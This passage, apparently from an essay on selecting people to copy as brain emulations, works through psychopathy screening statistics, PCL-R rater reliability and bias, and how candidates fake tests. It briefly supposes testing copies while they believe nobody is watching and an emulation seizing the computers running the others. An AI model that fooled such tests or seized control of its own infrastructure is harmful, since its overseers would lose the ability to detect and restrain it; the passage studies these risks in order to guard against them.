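A test can lower the rate further, but how much depends on the starting rate. If 4% of 10,000 candidates are psychopaths, a test that flags 80% of psychopaths and passes 90% of everyone else will flag 320 of the 400 psychopaths and pass the other 80. It will also pass 8,640 of the 9,600 other people and wrongly flag 960. So 8,720 people pass, and 80 of them (0.9%) are psychopaths. Only a quarter of the 1,280 people it flags are psychopaths.

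If the psychopaths are good enough liars to cut the test's detection rate to 30%, it misses 280 of them, and 3.1% of those who pass are psychopaths. The test has then achieved very little:

| Rate before the test | Share of psychopaths the test catches | Rate among those who pass | Psychopaths among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 80% | 0.9% | 25% |
| 4% | 30% | 3.1% | 11% |
| 1.2% | 80% | 0.3% | 9% |
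| 1.2% | 30% | 0.9% | 4% |

In a court or a workplace, 960 false accusations would be a scandal, but they matter less to a project that needs only a few templates and can turn people away without giving a reason. Such a project could use a much stricter test. If the test caught 95% of psychopaths and cleared only half of everyone else, 0.4% of the people it cleared would be psychopaths.

A second test helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it catches 80% of the psychopaths who passed the first test, the rate among those who pass both falls from 0.9% to 0.2%. But the 80 psychopaths who passed the first test may have done so because they are good liars. If they all pass the second test too, the rate rises slightly, to 1.0%, because the second test has removed another tenth of the harmless candidates and none of the psychopaths.

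### When a lot depends on the score

The best evidence on how well the PCL-R works when the stakes are high comes from courts, mostly in the United States, where some hearings determine whether sex offenders stay locked up after their sentences end. The usual measure of agreement between raters is the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when their scores match perfectly and close to 0 when they agree no better than chance.

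Olver, Stockdale and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability and Validity of the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised in the Assessment of Risk*, pooled studies of agreement in real cases and found an average of 0.70. They wrote to defend the checklist, and Hare, who earns royalties from it, was one of them. *Predicting Institutional Violence*, a study of Mexican prisoners, gives 0.87 for research settings. The lowest figure here comes from Palo Alto University's *What should forensic psychologists know about PCL-R training for field reliability challenges* and describes experts working for opposite sides:

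| Setting | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|
| Research | 0.87 |
| Canadian cases | 0.83 |
| European cases | 0.67 |
| American cases | 0.65 |
| Opposing experts in an early American study | 0.39 |

Critics of the checklist argue that such disagreement makes it unfit for decisions about the death penalty. They assume an agreement of 0.60, the figure Miller, Otto and colleagues found in *Reliability of Risk Assessment Measures Used in Sexually Violent Predator Proceedings*. At that level, the true percentile of someone with an average score could be anywhere from the 11th to the 89th, according to Palo Alto University's *What not to use in assessing risk for institutional violence*. Olver and colleagues reply that other risk tests do no better in court and that training helps. Palo Alto University's *Evaluator Differences in PCL-R Scores Suggest Need for Training* supports the point about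 training. The 14 evaluators it describes, who had scored 558 offenders, differed widely, but the 11 who had attended a workshop differed less.

Experts disagree more when opposing sides hire them. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same case files, and led each to believe that either the prosecution or the defence had hired them. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than the others, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. In real cases, the gap on the PCL-R has been about as large, at 0.78. When two neutral raters rescored 44 disputed cases from the files, they agreed almost perfectly with each other (0.95) but hardly at all with the experts for either side (0.29 and 0.14).

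An emulation company that had already spent a lot of money on a candidate would have a strong interest in a low score. In a sample of 385 prisoners that Olver and colleagues analysed, PCL-R scores had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, so an agreement of 0.70 implies a typical error of about 3.6 points. A neutral rater would score a candidate whose true score is 33 above 30 about 80% of the time. A gap of 0.78 standard deviations is about 5 points. If a rater hired by the company leaned half that far in the candidate's favour, the chance of a score above 30 would fall to 55%, and if the rater leaned the full 5 points, it would fall to 28%. A friendly rater could therefore distort the result as much as a candidate who lies very well.

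Candidates can also lower their own scores. Olver and colleagues cite a study in which jail inmates with more of the interpersonal and emotional traits of psychopathy were better at hiding antisocial behaviour and lowering their scores on several risk tests. They also cite a meta-analysis in which checklist scores predicted antisocial behaviour better when raters used only the files (0.60 standard deviations) than when they also interviewed the person (0.52). The difference is small, but it suggests that talking to a psychopath can make a rater's judgement worse. The successful people a project would be most likely to consider rarely have extensive files.

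Althaus and Baumann hope for tests that people can't manipulate, such as brain scans that detect pleasure at the sight of someone in pain. They acknowledge that researchers would have to develop such a test on known psychopaths, most of whom come from prisons and clinics, so it might not recognise those who have never been caught. They also consider tests that measure a personality trait from how people perform tasks, without revealing the trait, but the few that exist seem to have low validity.

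Unlike a court, an emulation project could test a copy of the person instead of the person. Engineers could put the copy in situations where it thought nobody was watching, then restore it from a backup after each test so that it remembered nothing. These tests might be much harder to cheat on than an interview, provided the copy couldn't tell them from real life. But if the candidate knew about the plan before the scan, the copy would remember it, and hiding the plan would mean scanning someone without proper consent.

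Until such tests exist, a project should be careful about picking whoever scores best. Suppose each of 100 people on a shortlist has a 1% chance of being a dangerous person who can fake a perfect result. There is a 63% chance that the shortlist includes at least one such person, and if fakers always beat honest candidates, there is the same chance that a faker wins. Drawing a name at random from the same shortlist would carry a risk of only 1%. It would be safer to use the test to reject people with bad scores and then hold a lottery among everyone who passes.

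### Ordinary selfishness

These calculations count only psychopaths as dangerous. But according to *What is malevolence?*, almost nobody is perfectly impartial, and most people care far more about their own interests than impartial kindness would justify. A project that avoids the 1.2% would still almost certainly copy someone who favours himself, his family and his own political side.

Whether copying a psychopath or copying an ordinary selfish person is the greater risk depends on how much more harm the psychopath would do. At a rate of 1.2%, there are about 82 other people for every psychopath. If a psychopath with great power would do 82 times as much harm as an ordinary person with the same power, the two possibilities contribute equally to the expected harm (harm multiplied by probability). At a rate of 3.9%, the ratio needed is only about 25, and at 0.2%, it is about 500. Nobody has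 a good estimate of the actual ratio. It would be enormous if psychopaths with absolute power committed genocide and ordinary people merely enriched their friends, and small if most people became tyrants once nobody could stop them.

Because dark traits lie on a continuum, harm could also rise steadily with them. The table assumes that the trait follows a bell curve and that each extra standard deviation multiplies the expected harm by a fixed amount:

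| Effect of one extra standard deviation | Share of expected harm from the top 1.2% of people | Share from people less than one standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles the harm | 6% | 62% |
| Triples the harm | 12% | 46% |
| Multiplies the harm by ten | 52% | 10% |
| No harm at all below the cut-off | 100% | 0% |

If harm doubles with each standard deviation, a perfect test for psychopathy would remove very little of it, because most of the harm comes from people who are not psychopaths. In that case, choosing someone one standard deviation kinder than average would halve the expected harm. If harm rises tenfold with each standard deviation, excluding the top 1.2% removes about half of it. Real checklist scores have a longer tail, which would give the extreme cases a larger share of the harm in the first three rows.

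If harm instead rises in a straight line with a person's score, excluding the top 1.2% of people lowers the average score by only 0.03 standard deviations and so prevents almost no harm. Babiak's managers would then be no worse than the public as a source of templates. If only extreme scorers do harm, the same managers would be several times as dangerous as the public.

### A thousand copies of one person

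Giving power to a thousand emulations instead of one might seem to spread the risk. It does so only if they are copies of different people. Averaging works when errors are independent, so that one person's cruelty is offset by other people's decency, and copies of the same person start with the same faults. At a rate of 3.9%, the two cases compare as follows:

| | 1,000 copies of one person | One copy each of 1,000 people |
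|---|---|---|
| Average number of psychopathic emulations | 39 | 39 |
| Chance of at least one | 3.9% | almost 100% |
| Chance that they are a majority | 3.9% | almost zero |

The average number of psychopathic emulations is the same either way, so the choice wouldn't affect the expected harm if each one did a fixed amount of harm regardless of the others. The choice matters when the emulations can restrain each other. A few dozen callous officials among a thousand may do limited damage if the rest can outvote or dismiss them, but nobody would be left to restrain a thousand callous copies. Even ten different templates would help a great deal if decisions needed a majority. The chance that six or more were psychopaths would be less than one in a million if the project chose them independently.

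Using many different people would be the more dangerous choice if a single emulation could cause a catastrophe on its own, for example by releasing a virus or seizing control of the computers that run the others. With a thousand templates, at least one would almost certainly be a psychopath. To benefit from variety, a project would therefore first need to prevent any one emulation from acting alone.

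Copying a variety of people could also reduce the risk from ordinary selfishness. A thousand copies of one man might all favour the same family, whereas a thousand different people would each favour themselves and their own families, so their demands would conflict and they would have to bargain.
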